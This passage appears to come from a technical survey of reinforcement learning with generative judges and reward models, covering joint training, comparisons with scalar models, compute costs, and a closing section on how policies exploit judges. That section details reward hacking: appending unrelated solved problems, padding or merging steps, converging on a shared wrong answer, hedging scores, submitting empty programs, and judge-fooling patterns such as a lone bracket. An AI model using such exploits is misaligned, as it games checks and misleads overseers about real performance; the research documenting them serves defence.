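Training the judge on labels from other models produced similar gains in process accuracy, which suggests that it was not just picking up the habits of the stronger model whose votes supplied the original labels. With OpenCUA-72B as the labeller, the desktop judge's accuracy rose from 83.4% to 89.9%, and with gpt-oss-20b, the ALFWorld judge's rose from 40.5% to 52.2%. Accuracy also improved on steps by models not used in training. On ALFWorld trajectories from a Llama model, it rose from 56.5% to 72.7%, a larger gain than on trajectories from the original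 policy model.

Updating the judge improved the policy more in ALFWorld than on the desktop. It added 4.5 and 2.5 percentage points on the two ALFWorld test sets, or about six and three tasks. On OSWorld's held-out tasks, it added 0.2 points, less than one task. Adapting the tasks raised scores further in every row, but some of that improvement may come from giving the policy more suitable practice rather than from a better judge.

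In RLAnything's programming experiments, the "judge" writes test cases for programs. A test that every correct program passes earns reward for each wrong program it catches, and a faulty test loses reward for each wrong program it lets through. Joint training raised the share of correct tests on LiveBench from 27.8% to 73.3%, and task adaptation raised it to 78.9%. The judge improved far more here than in the other settings, probably because running a test against known programs shows directly whether it works, whereas an outcome is weak evidence about any single step.

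The programs themselves improved much less when only the judge's training was added, by 1.2 points on LiveBench, 0.3 on LiveCodeBench and 0.7 on CodeContests. The policy's reward came only from the dataset's own tests, so a better test writer had no obvious way to help it. These differences may just be variation between training runs. The desktop gains from updating the judge are about the same size. The ALFWorld gains are larger and so more convincing.

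### Known answers as an anchor

If a judge learns only from its own votes, nothing corrects its errors, and its votes may come to suit the policy without being accurate. Joint training therefore needs a source of information that neither model can change. RLAnything uses the outcome check. *RL Tango* similarly uses the known answers to mathematics problems, but applies them to a verdict on the whole solution.

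In *RL Tango*, the judge reads a complete solution, gives a verdict on every step and ends with a final verdict. The policy learns from both the answer check and the step verdicts. The judge earns a reward of 1 if its final verdict matches the answer check, plus up to 0.8 for correct formatting. It can therefore approve nine steps of a failed solution, reject the tenth and still earn full reward for calling the solution wrong. *RLAnything* scores the judge's vote on each step by whether it fits the outcome, so it penalises the judge for approving a good step in a failed attempt.

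Class imbalance caused a failure in *RL Tango* like the one Theorem 2 describes. Early in training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the judge quickly learned to answer "incorrect" every time. *RL Tango* fixed this by giving the rarer kind of solution more weight. It multiplied the judge's advantages for each kind, correct or incorrect, by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of solutions of that kind. With 10 correct solutions and 90 incorrect ones, each correct solution counts three times as much as an incorrect one, which reduces the overall imbalance from 9:1 to 3:1. RLAnything instead changes the tasks to get a better balance.

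The judge trained alone for 40 updates before it began to guide the policy, then trained once for every three policy updates. In the GRPO version, the weight on its step verdicts shrank from 0.1 to 0.001 so that any flaws in the judge would matter less later on. After 200 policy updates, the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer check alone. The gain on MATH500 was from 74.6% to 81.4%, so the improvement doesn't come only from the small AIME tests. The policy matched GRPO's final MATH500 accuracy after 60 updates. The judge started from a general model that was worse at mathematics than the policy's starting model, so the policy was not just copying a stronger teacher.

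A smaller experiment tested whether both models had to learn. The task was to join the last letters of several words, so a program could check every step. With a frozen judge, misleading step verdicts kept the policy from improving for the first 20 updates, and it never caught up with the baseline. With a frozen policy, the judge improved at first and then stalled. When both trained together, the policy reached its best accuracy and the judge improved at both step and final verdicts, although its accuracy reward depended only on the final verdict.

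### A checker that is reliable only when it says yes

An automatic checker that compares mathematical answers may fail to recognise a correct one in an unusual format. In *COOPER*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used checker on a set containing 549 correct answers. It accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, so its precision was 96%, but it missed 37% of the correct answers.

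The method treats solutions the checker accepts as correct. In each round, it takes an accepted solution from the current policy, and a helper model rewrites it to end in a wrong answer. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered version. This is a scalar reward model that takes the reference answer as input, not a judge, but it also has to be kept up to date as the policy changes.

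The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Source of the policy's reward | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.93% | 38.50% |
| Checker alone | 57.48% | 42.19% |
| Frozen reward model | 38.91% | 24.80% |
| Updated reward model | 58.02% | 42.69% |

Without updates to the reward model, the Qwen policy fell to 16 points below its untrained score. Updating the reward model prevented this but beat the checker alone by only about half a point, so the case for joint training here depends mostly on whether a developer needs a reward model at all.

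The updates did not make the reward model noticeably more accurate in general. Its score on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout training. The benefit must have come from changes in how it scored the current policy's solutions, which a fixed test may not detect. RLAnything's judge accuracies need caution for the same reason, since Wang and colleagues measured the main ones on trajectories the policy model generated before it was trained.

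### One model in both roles

Using one model as both policy and judge saves memory and lets each skill support the other. However, the model's misconceptions can then affect both its work and its verdicts, so the choice of anchor is especially important.

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the danger by never using the model's verdicts as the policy's reward. The model answers a question several times, and a rule compares each answer with the known one. These checked answers provide both the policy's rewards and new judging exercises, in which the model decides whether an answer is correct, picks the better of two, or corrects a wrong one. A mistaken verdict lowers the model's reward in the exercise but can't reward a wrong solution.

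For a 7-billion-parameter model that also reads images, the full method raised the average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 49.1% to 58.8% and the average on tests of judging from 42.0% to 54.1%. Training only on solving problems raised the averages to 55.2% and 50.0%, so much of the improvement in judging came without any practice at it. For a text-only model, however, training only on solving problems slightly lowered the judging score, while the full method raised it from 45.3% to 57.3%.

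The method also has the model check and revise its answers at test time, which complicates the comparison in mathematics. When the model trained only on problems did the same, it reached 56.6%, narrowing the full method's lead to 2.2 points. The untrained model's score fell from 49.1% to 39.9% with this procedure, because it often misjudged its answers and its revisions didn't help.

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by rewarding the model with its own scores. For open-ended instructions, which have no known answer, the model writes eight responses, scores them all in one reply, and uses the scores as rewards in GRPO. To anchor its scoring to outside judgments, the model also scores a separate set of responses that people or other AI models have already ranked. Its reward for this is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs it puts in the right order minus the share it puts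 in the wrong order. If the right order is A, B, C and the model's scores imply A, C, B, two pairs are right and one is wrong, so the reward is 1/3. The model trains on ranked responses and checkable problems for 100 updates before it starts scoring its own responses.

Lu and colleagues varied the mixture of training data. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and RewardBench how well it recognises the better response:

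| Training of a 7-billion-parameter model | AlpacaEval | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Separate generative judge | 42.24 | 83.55 |
| Rankings and checkable problems | 31.43 | 85.15 |
| Rankings and open-ended instructions | 43.11 | 84.70 |
| Checkable problems and open-ended instructions | – | 62.39 |
| All three | 44.84 | – |

For the separate judge, the RewardBench score measures the judge itself, while the AlpacaEval score measures the policy it trained. When trained without rankings, the combined model was a poor judge, scoring only about 5 points higher than before training. Evidently, the model's own scores couldn't replace the rankings as an anchor.

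The paper's two main results, 44.84 on AlpacaEval and 85.15 on RewardBench, come from different runs. The model that scored 85.15 as a judge never used its own scores as rewards, because its training contained no open-ended instructions. Its result supports training judges on reasoning problems as well as rankings. The run with rankings and open-ended instructions is better evidence for a shared model. It beat the separate judge on both measures, though by only about one point each. With all three kinds of data, the shared model also scored 16.46% on AIME problems, compared with 12.08% for a policy trained with the separate judge. On a newer base model, Qwen3-8B, the shared model scored slightly lower on AIME, 21.25% against 22.50%.

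### Learning the criteria while the scorer stays fixed

Another option is to freeze the judge and train a separate model to write its criteria. In *EvoLM* (2026), training alternates between the policy and the criteria writer. The policy learns from the frozen judge's scores, and the criteria writer learns from pairs of the policy's responses. As the policy improves and its responses become harder to tell apart, the writer has to find more specific criteria. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) has a similar design, with 8-billion-parameter models as policy and criteria writer and a frozen judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. The method compares eight sets of criteria at a time on the same stored responses. A frozen judge can't drift during training, but it also can't get better at applying a demanding criterion.

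*ARCO* (2026) applies changing criteria to agents that take many steps, and it updates the step evaluator on the policy's trajectories. For the first few epochs, the policy learns only from outcomes, so the evaluator has time to adapt before its scores affect the policy. A penalty keeps the evaluator close to a frozen copy of its starting version. To compute the policy's advantage at each step, *ARCO* sums the scores from that step to the end of the trajectory, as in GRPO's version for step rewards.

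### Checking the criticism itself

Mathematical proofs are harder to use in joint training because there may be no final answer to compare. A judge can also reject a flawed proof by citing an error it invented, and rewarding only the verdict would reinforce this behavior. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) therefore adds meta-verification, which checks whether the problems the judge reports are real. This greatly reduced invented errors. Meta-verification resembles the separate checker in STEP-GRM, but here it supports a judge that improves in alternation with the model writing the proofs.

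The proof writer learns to check its proofs for faults and fix them before submitting them, and it performed strongly on competition mathematics. As its proofes become harder to check, the system spends more computation on verifying them and uses the results as new training labels for the judge. This removes the major cost of human labeling, but the labels are less reliable than known answers. Repeated checks can catch occasional errors, but an error that every check misses would enter the judge's training data.

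## Generative judges compared with scalar reward models

Generative judges cost far more to run than scalar reward models, so a developer needs evidence that the judges give better rewards. Most published comparisons can't show this because the two kinds of model had different base models or training data. In the better-matched comparisons, generative models are clearly better at ranking responses, but the policies trained with them are only slightly better.

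### Comparisons on equal terms

*RRC* (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using the same labelled preferences. The generative model was much better at ranking responses, but it brought only marginal improvements when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. The paper attributes this to the fact that reinforcement learning needs a number for every response, which a scalar model learns to give, while a generative model learns to name a preference. The researchers therefore had to use the probability of the generative model's label as the reward, and that probability reflects confidence in a verdict rather than the quality of a response.

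An experiment on product search had a similar result. *SHE* (2025) compared GRPO without a reward model, with a scalar one and with a generative one, on 13,000 samples from online data. The macro F1 scores, which average the F1 over all categories, were 77.04, 77.31 and 77.66. The two reward models are nearly tied, since the 0.35-point gap between them is about the sampling error of an accuracy near 77% on that many samples.

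In *GRAM* (2025), the scalar model was more accurate on test data that resembled its training data, and the generative model was more accurate on other data. *GRAM* suggests that generative training is harder, because the model has to handle two responses and an instruction in one sequence, and that this variety forces it to generalise. Generalisation should matter in policy training, since the policy's responses change as it learns, but the marginal gains in *RRC* suggest that it isn't enough by itself.

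### Same data, different base models

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained both kinds of model on a new set of over 40,000 human preferences. They started the scalar models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They tried and failed to train a generative judge from the same model, and concluded that a judge needs a base model that already reasons before it answers. They switched to a related 49-billion-parameter reasoning model for the judge, so the two kinds of model share training data but have different base models.

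The models were tested on two benchmarks. RM-Bench pairs a good response with a version that contains a deliberate error, sometimes a single changed word. JudgeBench pairs correct and incorrect responses to questions on general knowledge, logic, mathematics and coding.

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, judge | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, all | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
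| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer2, an older set | 77.3% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

The generative judges scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, the scalar model got one more of JudgeBench's 350 pairs right, which is a tie in practice. Comparing only the best model of each kind narrows the gap to 1.8 points on RM-Bench and 1.4 on JudgeBench.

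With the English and the multilingual data, the judges' lead on RM-Bench came entirely from mathematics and code. The multilingual judge scored 91.9% in mathematics, against 82.4% for the scalar model, and 74.7% against 66.8% in code. The scalar model scored higher in chat, with 86.2% against 77.2%, and slightly higher in safety. Writing out a check probably helps most when there is something to calculate. But the judge's base model was also trained to reason, and the study has no scalar model built on the same base, so the base may explain part of the lead.

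Reasoning did little to prevent a preference for style. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the worse response is longer or has more formatting. The multilingual scalar model chose the better response in 80.0% of these pairs, and the multilingual judge did so in 75.1%. With the English data, the scalar model scored 71.1% and the judge 72.1%.

### Results across many models

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares a wider range of models on RM-Bench and two other preference benchmarks. The paper's own judge first picks the few criteria that matter most for the question and notes possible problems, then rereads the responses with those in mind. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 84.2%, while the best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%.

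The scalar model still had the highest score on RewardBench, the oldest of the three benchmarks, with 95.1% against 92.1%. That lead may not mean much because, according to Wang and colleagues in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, RewardBench is nearly saturated and contains clues that reveal the preferred answer. In its mathematics pairs, for example, the preferred answers appear in a box and the rejected ones after the words "# Answer", so a model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

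On RM-Bench, the same scalar model scored 70.9% and the judge scored 85.9%. In the HelpSteer3 results, a scalar model of the same size reached 82.4% with better training data, which closes most of the gap. This result contradicts Jiao and colleagues, who take such gaps as a sign that scalar models reach a ceiling on reasoning.

Small judges can also do badly. JudgeLRM, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 64.3%, below all nine scalar models in the comparison. Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps only above 14 billion parameters, but their own 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.6%, so training evidently matters as much as size.

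### Accuracy and the resulting policy

A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues used three scalar models to train the same policy, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They then tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, where the policy had scored 62.4 before training:

| Scalar reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy on Arena Hard |
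|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 |

The model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest policy, 11 points behind the policy from the English model, which scored far lower on both benchmarks. Each policy was trained on prompts from its own reward model's training data, which may explain part of the difference, and style may explain some of it too. Length affected the English model's judgments much more. It chose the better of two concise responses 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the worse response was long. If Arena Hard's judge, also a language model, favors long answers, this weakness would have raised the score of the English model's policy.

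Raychev and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they trained policies with successive versions of one 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. The most accurate version did not necessarily produce the best policy.

### Ties and false precision

One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy benchmarks measure how often a judge picks the better of two responses, while GRPO depends on useful differences among a group of rewards. If a judge outputs only true or false, and two responses each pass with probability $p$, they tie with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is never below one half, and at $p = 0.9$ it is 82%. With scores spread evenly over an eleven-point scale, it would be 9%.

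*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for judges to assess medical and scientific answers against a list of weighted criteria: a true/false verdict on each criterion, or a rating from 0 to 10. With true/false verdicts, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first two criteria gets 0.8, and so does another answer that covers the same two points far better.

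The study measured ties as the share of answer pairs with equal rewards and as the share of uniform groups, in which every answer gets the same reward. For example, in a group of eight answers with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, or 54%. The group still provides a training signal, but the six tied answers all get an advantage of +0.47, so the policy can't learn which of them was best. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, and the share of uniform groups in seven.

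With the stronger judge, gpt-oss-20b, ratings also trained better policies than true/false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet this judge's ratings agreed less well than its true/false verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models in all four settings the researchers checked. The ratings presumably trained better policies despite being less accurate because they separated more answers. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings did better in only three of eight comparisons, so extra rating levels seem to help only if the judge can use them sensibly.

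A finer scale can also make a judge harder to train. When Jiao and colleagues rewarded their judge for scoring the strength of a preference from −3 to 3, instead of just picking the winner, its accuracy fell. They suggest that it learned to predict exact values at the expense of comparing the responses.

Scalar models, by contrast, almost never give tied scores, so nearly every group produces advantages, whether or not the differences mean anything. Scores of 2.01, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99 standardise to +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, as do scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1. If the four responses are equally good, the policy learns from noise, whereas a tie would have left it unchanged. A judge whose reward is the probability of its verdict, as in the method Zang and colleagues describe, also gives finely graded scores and so carries the same risk.

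### When every score is the same

An untrained judge may use very little of its scale. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a policy, the planner, to write reasoning that a second, frozen model turns into a program. Half of the planner's reward depends on whether the program passes its tests. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the frozen model's chance of success.

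Suppose the judge gives every piece of reasoning the same score $c$. If $q$ is the chance of success with the reasoning and $q_0$ the chance without it, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,q + 0.5\,c\,(q - q_0) = 0.5(1+c)\,q - 0.5\,c\,q_0.$$

All attempts in a group concern the same problem, so the last term is the same for each and standardisation removes it. Standardisation also cancels the factor $0.5(1+c)$. This leaves the attempts ranked by their chance of success, exactly as they would be without a judge.

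Han and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to score reasoning, and it gave the top score to 573 of 600 samples. The policy trained with its scores averaged 51.5% on four programming benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for a policy trained on test results alone and 54.9% for one trained with a scalar reward model. That reward model had been trained on groups containing one sound piece of reasoning and several subtly flawed versions, so it had learned to distinguish between attempts at the same problem.

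The scalar model did better, but the comparison was uneven because only the scalar model was trained for the task. How the researchers combined its score with the test result also mattered. When they added the two directly, without multiplying the score by the improvement in the chance of success, the policy averaged only 51.6%.

### Whether the written reasoning helps

A generative judge differs from a scalar reward model in both its output format and its written reasoning. To isolate the effect of the reasoning, *ScalePRM* compares its three output formats on the same 14-billion-parameter base model and uses only the final verdict to reward the policy.

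| Output | ProcessBench F1 | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | – | 33.53% |
| Step verdicts | 67.5 | 34.0% |
| Reasoning and step verdicts | 65.7 | 41.13% |

The model that reasons was slightly worse at finding errors but trained a better policy. The accuracies are averages over MATH-500 and two AIME competitions, and the size of the gap depends on how the researchers sampled solutions. In their detailed results, the policy trained with the reasoning model averages 45.1% when it writes one solution per problem, compared with 42.1% for the policy trained without reasoning. Over 16 solutions per problem, the averages are 44.3% and 37.5%. The lead is between 3 and 7 points in every version, so it probably isn't an accident of sampling, though repeated training runs would be stronger evidence.

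The two columns may not match because they measure different things. If the first error is in step 4 and the judge marks step 5 as the first error, it fails on ProcessBench, but its final verdict of "incorrect" is still right, and so is the reward. The reasoning judge could therefore be worse at locating errors but better at recognising wrong solutions. Testing the final verdicts on the policy's own solutions would settle this.

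The comparison also depends on the choice of problems. The model that reasons scored higher on ProcessBench's MATH problems (70.3 against 67.9) but lower on its grade-school and Omni-MATH problems. The benchmark average weights all four sets equally, while the policy trained on a different mixture.

Reasoning may also help a reward model stay accurate as the policy changes. A model that gives verdicts directly has to recognise errors from patterns in its training data, so it may miss new kinds of errors that the policy starts making, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can redo the calculation. This would fit *GRAM*'s result on unfamiliar data, but nobody has tested it in *ScalePRM*'s setting.

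Raychev and colleagues found the opposite when they compared thinking and answer-only judges. They rated the policies on an Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. The trained answer-only judge produced a policy that peaked at 961, while the trained thinking judge's policy peaked at 803. On the standard scale, the first would win about 71% of comparisons. Without training, the thinking judge had been the better of the two. The trained thinking judge's policy later fell to 501, below the 542 that the untrained thinking judge's policy had at the same point.

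Zhang and colleagues got mixed results with their criteria-based judges. Writing a critique before the verdict led to a better policy than giving only a verdict in seven of sixteen cases, a worse one in eight and a tie in one. Putting the critique after the verdict gave the best result in twelve of the sixteen. With Qwen2.5-3B, this order beat the verdict-only format in seven of eight cases and tied in the other. A critique can't influence a verdict that comes before it, so this difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. For gpt-oss-20b, comparing the formats gives weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning, because that model can reason before its visible reply.

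These results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly with judgments that take several steps, such as checking a derivation. Checking whether a medical answer mentions a side effect usually doesn't take several steps, and writing a critique first may even lead a weak judge to reverse a correct initial judgment. More reasoning isn't always better. Jiao and colleagues' judge was most accurate with two passes and got worse with three or four, possibly because it began to report errors that weren't there.

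### Repeatability and inspection

A scalar model gives the same response the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences, but a judge that samples its reasoning can reach different verdicts on the same response. Zhang and colleagues had their judges assess each answer five times, and the verdicts were most consistent when the judge wrote no critique. They also varied the instructions between strict, neutral and lenient. In seven of eight settings, this changed verdicts least when the judge wrote its critique after the verdict.

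Variation in a generative judge's scores also makes averaging them useful, whereas a scalar model gives the same response the same score every time. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, averaging 32 judgments raised the best judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 85.5% on RM-Bench and from 75.1% to 78.6% on JudgeBench.

The clearest practical difference is that people can read what a judge wrote. *SHE* reports that its developers couldn't identify the reasons behind the scalar model's scores, which made errors harder to diagnose. A judge's text can also be useful beyond scoring, as in the summaries RLAnything uses to rewrite tasks.

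But a judge's written reasons can be wrong even when its verdict is correct. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found flawed critiques behind 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge. Using another model to check the critiques is unreliable. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly told sound from flawed 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49% of the time. When the models could compare the main points with a human critique of the same responses, the figures rose to 92% and 86%. Checking critiques therefore still depends on people who know what a good one would contain.

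### The cost of one update

The number of judgments in one policy update is the product of four quantities:

| Training setup | Tasks | Trajectories | Steps | Votes | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAnything, desktop | 12 | 8 | up to 30 | 3 | up to 8,640 |
| RLAnything, ALFWorld | 16 | 8 | up to 40 | 3 | up to 15,360 |
| *ScalePRM* | 256 | 16 | 1 (whole solution) | 1 | 4,096 |

A scalar model would need only one score per step, or 2,880 for the desktop setup. Each score would also take less computation than a judgment. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold, because a score takes about as much computation as generating one token, while a judgment can take hundreds of tokens.

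Jiao and colleagues measured the delay on two H100 graphics processors:

| Model | Kind | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | Scalar | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion | Judge | 5.1 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Judge | 10.3 |
| Two-pass judge, 8 billion | Judge | 9.5 |
| Two-pass judge, 14 billion | Judge | 15.9 |

At 5.1 seconds each, 8,640 judgments made in sequence would take just over 12 hours, while the small scalar model would score the 2,880 steps in 43 seconds. Real systems process many judgments at once. If the hardware could handle 128 in parallel without slowing down, the judgments would take under six minutes, which is tolerable but still significant when a run has 240 updates. At 500 tokens per judgment, judging would use about a billion tokens over such a run. These figures are rough because the measured models compared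 pairs of responses and didn't read screenshots.

RLAnything makes three judgments per step, so judging may well require more text than acting. *SHE*, which keeps its training set small, reports that its stepwise approach takes about 1.5 times the total training resources of standard methods.

Jiao and colleagues argue that the delay matters less in asynchronous training, where the system computes rewards while the policy continues to learn. This reduces waiting but not computation. Assessing several things in one call reduces computation but lowers quality somewhat. When Zhang and colleagues had their judge assess all the criteria for an answer together, uniform groups became more common in all eight settings, and the resulting policy was better in only six of sixteen comparisons.

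### What developers use

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained their policies with scalar reward models, although their generative judges were more accurate. They considered the judges much less practical for reinforcement learning because of the computation required, and recommended them for small evaluations instead. *Think Twice*, also from NVIDIA, argues for using judges in training because reward quality is often a bigger bottleneck than speed.

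DeepSeek uses a generative judge to evaluate mathematical proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2. Finding a flaw in a proof takes several steps of reasoning, so the judge's extra computation is easier to justify for proofs than for general chat.

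## How policies exploit judges that score steps

Reinforcement learning makes whatever a judge approves more likely, including work that it approves by mistake. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the share of answers that a judge accepts as

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f,$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The policy can raise $p$ by solving more problems or by making its wrong answers more acceptable, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. If it solves 20% of the problems and the judge never rejects a correct answer, raising $f$ from 0.65 to 0.9 lifts the approval rate from 72% to 92% without one extra problem solved.

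Standardisation can turn a single mistaken vote into the largest possible advantage. Suppose eight agents all fail the cup task, and the only approving vote at one step goes to an agent that wrote "the cup is now clean" without having washed it. That agent's step gets an advantage of +2.65, and since the judge will probably make the same mistake again, training keeps rewarding the false claim.

### Three exploits and the formulas behind them

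*ScalePRM*, a paper first posted in December 2025 as *SPARK*, describes three exploits that appeared when its judges' scores were used to train a policy on mathematics. (This is not the *SPARK* of Liu, Zang and colleagues, which trains one model as both policy and judge.) In the first, the reward was the judge's final verdict on the whole response. The policy learned to follow a failed attempt at the problem with an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one task, it had to work out how many minutes a walk takes, including a coffee stop. It answered 2.5, which was a walking speed, and went on to multiply a small matrix by −1/2. The correct answer was 204, but the judge gave the response full marks, apparently for the matrix.

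This reward does not tie the verdict to the question asked. Training rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on MATH-500 and the AIME competitions fell almost to zero. The judge that explained its verdict on each step failed as quickly as the one that gave step verdicts without explanation. The judge that gave only a final verdict lasted longest, until about update 400.

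Multiplying the verdict by a format check fixed this. The check is 1 if the response has exactly one answer section, one boxed expression and nothing after the answer, and 0 otherwise. With it, training on the final verdict reached the 41.13% average reported earlier instead of collapsing.

The second exploit appeared when the reward included the share of approved steps, as in $0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y$. Suppose a correct solution has five steps and the judge rejects one. The reward is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 0.92. If the policy splits the four good steps into nineteen trivial ones, the judge rejects only one step in twenty and the reward rises to 0.98. The gain is only 0.06, but in a group with three solutions at 0.92 and one at 0.98, the padded solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so the only thing the policy can learn from the group is to write more steps.

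The policy did learn to pad its solutions. On a problem about number bases, it wrote 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 after 270, with the same correct answer both times. The first of the 39 steps was only a statement that the problem and its notation needed to be understood. The format check was in place but made no difference, because a padded solution is still well formed.

Selective advantage, the most accurate of the paper's four formulas, made the number of steps grow even faster when used without a penalty on steps. The judge missed more errors as solutions got longer. Under this formula, an approved step in a failed solution gets an advantage of zero, so if the judge flags one step in forty, only that step is penalized. Successful solutions keep nearly all of their positive advantages.

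The third exploit runs the other way. Global step rewards, the formula from RL Tango, give each approved step $+1/n$. Take two correct solutions with no errors, one written as a single step and the other as five:

| | One merged step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.2 each |
| After standardising over all six steps | +2.24 | −0.45 each |
| Summed from each step to the end | +2.24 | −2.24, −1.79, −1.34, −0.89, −0.45 |

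Because both final verdicts are the same, the step signal alone decides the update, even though its weight is only 0.2. In the experiments, the policy collapsed to single-step solutions. The policy could benefit even when a solution contained errors, because the judge tended to split the merged text into parts and mark the first part correct.

The researchers name "step penalties" as the remedy for both exploits of step count but give no formula, so the fix is hard to reproduce or assess. RL Tango's own training may have been less exposed to these exploits because it reduced the weight on step verdicts as training went on.

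Padding could still work in RLAnything, even though its reward neither uses the share of approved steps nor divides by the number of steps, and an agent's actions determine where its steps begin and end. The ALFWorld judge accepts reasonable exploration, so an agent could earn approval for each extra room it visits before finishing. Slow successes can also get larger advantages than quick ones, because the quick ones are absent from the later groups.

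### Agreement as a reward

The same researchers also tried training without a judge. The policy generated 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward if its answer matched the most common one. At first, this worked about as well as training on the known answers. Training collapsed after 150 updates because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

Suppose ten of the 16 solutions share a wrong answer and six give the right one. The wrong solutions get an advantage of +0.77 and the right ones −1.29, so the wrong answer becomes more common. Once all 16 solutions give it, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero, so nothing moves the policy away from the wrong answer.

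Rewarding the policy for confidence in its own text failed in a similar way. Rewards rose steadily, but accuracy again collapsed after about 150 updates as the policy became confidently wrong. Random rewards, decided by a coin flip that the policy couldn't influence, did less harm and left accuracy at its starting level of 29.67%.

### One model in both roles

When one model is both policy and judge, it can also make its own judging easier. *V1* trains a single model to write programs and to compare them in pairs. The model gives each program a score $v$ between 0 and 1, and the correct score $y$ is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if not. An obvious reward for judging is the average of $1 - |v - y|$ over the two programs.

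With this reward, the model learned to give every program a middling score. A score of 0.5 earns a reward of 0.5 whether or not the program works, so the model is never badly wrong, but its verdicts are useless. The average reward alone doesn't fully explain this "safe bet" collapse, because a model that is 60% sure a program works would earn 0.6 on average by giving it a 1. The model must have been either avoiding risk or unable to tell which programs work.

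As a safeguard, a threshold gives the model no reward for a program unless its score is within 0.2 of the truth. A score of 0.5 always earns zero, so the model can't earn reward by hedging. In a version that scored programs one at a time, leaving out the threshold also ruined the model's ability to write programs.

In the other collapse, the model submits empty programs. If it practises judging on pairs of failed programs, it can submit two empty ones, score both 0 and earn the full judging reward. *V1* therefore uses a pair for judging practice only if at least one program is correct. The model then gets no judging reward when all its programs fail, although an empty program paired with a correct one is still easy to judge. Both safeguards need test results, so they don't transfer directly to tasks without an automatic check.

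### Predicting which weakness a policy will find

A judge can have weaknesses that no policy discovers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict before training which ones would matter. They studied 14 kinds of empty response, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim that the answer is correct, which some judges accept even when given the reference answer. One judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of problems.

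Their predictor is exposure, which is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 responses per update, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time earns about 6.1 rewards per update. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of responses but is wrongly accepted 90% of the time earns about 0.7, so the policy should learn the first pattern sooner.

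The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, almost never produced these patterns by itself. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, and without intervention the policy exploited nothing in 300 updates. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns in its earlier fine-tuning data at different rates, then trained it with GRPO against seven judges, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. They also ran four tests in which a rule blocked one pattern, and six with only two planted patterns. The table shows how often each predictor named the first pattern that the policy exploited:

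| Predictor | Main runs with exploitation | One pattern blocked | Two patterns planted |
|---|---|---|---|
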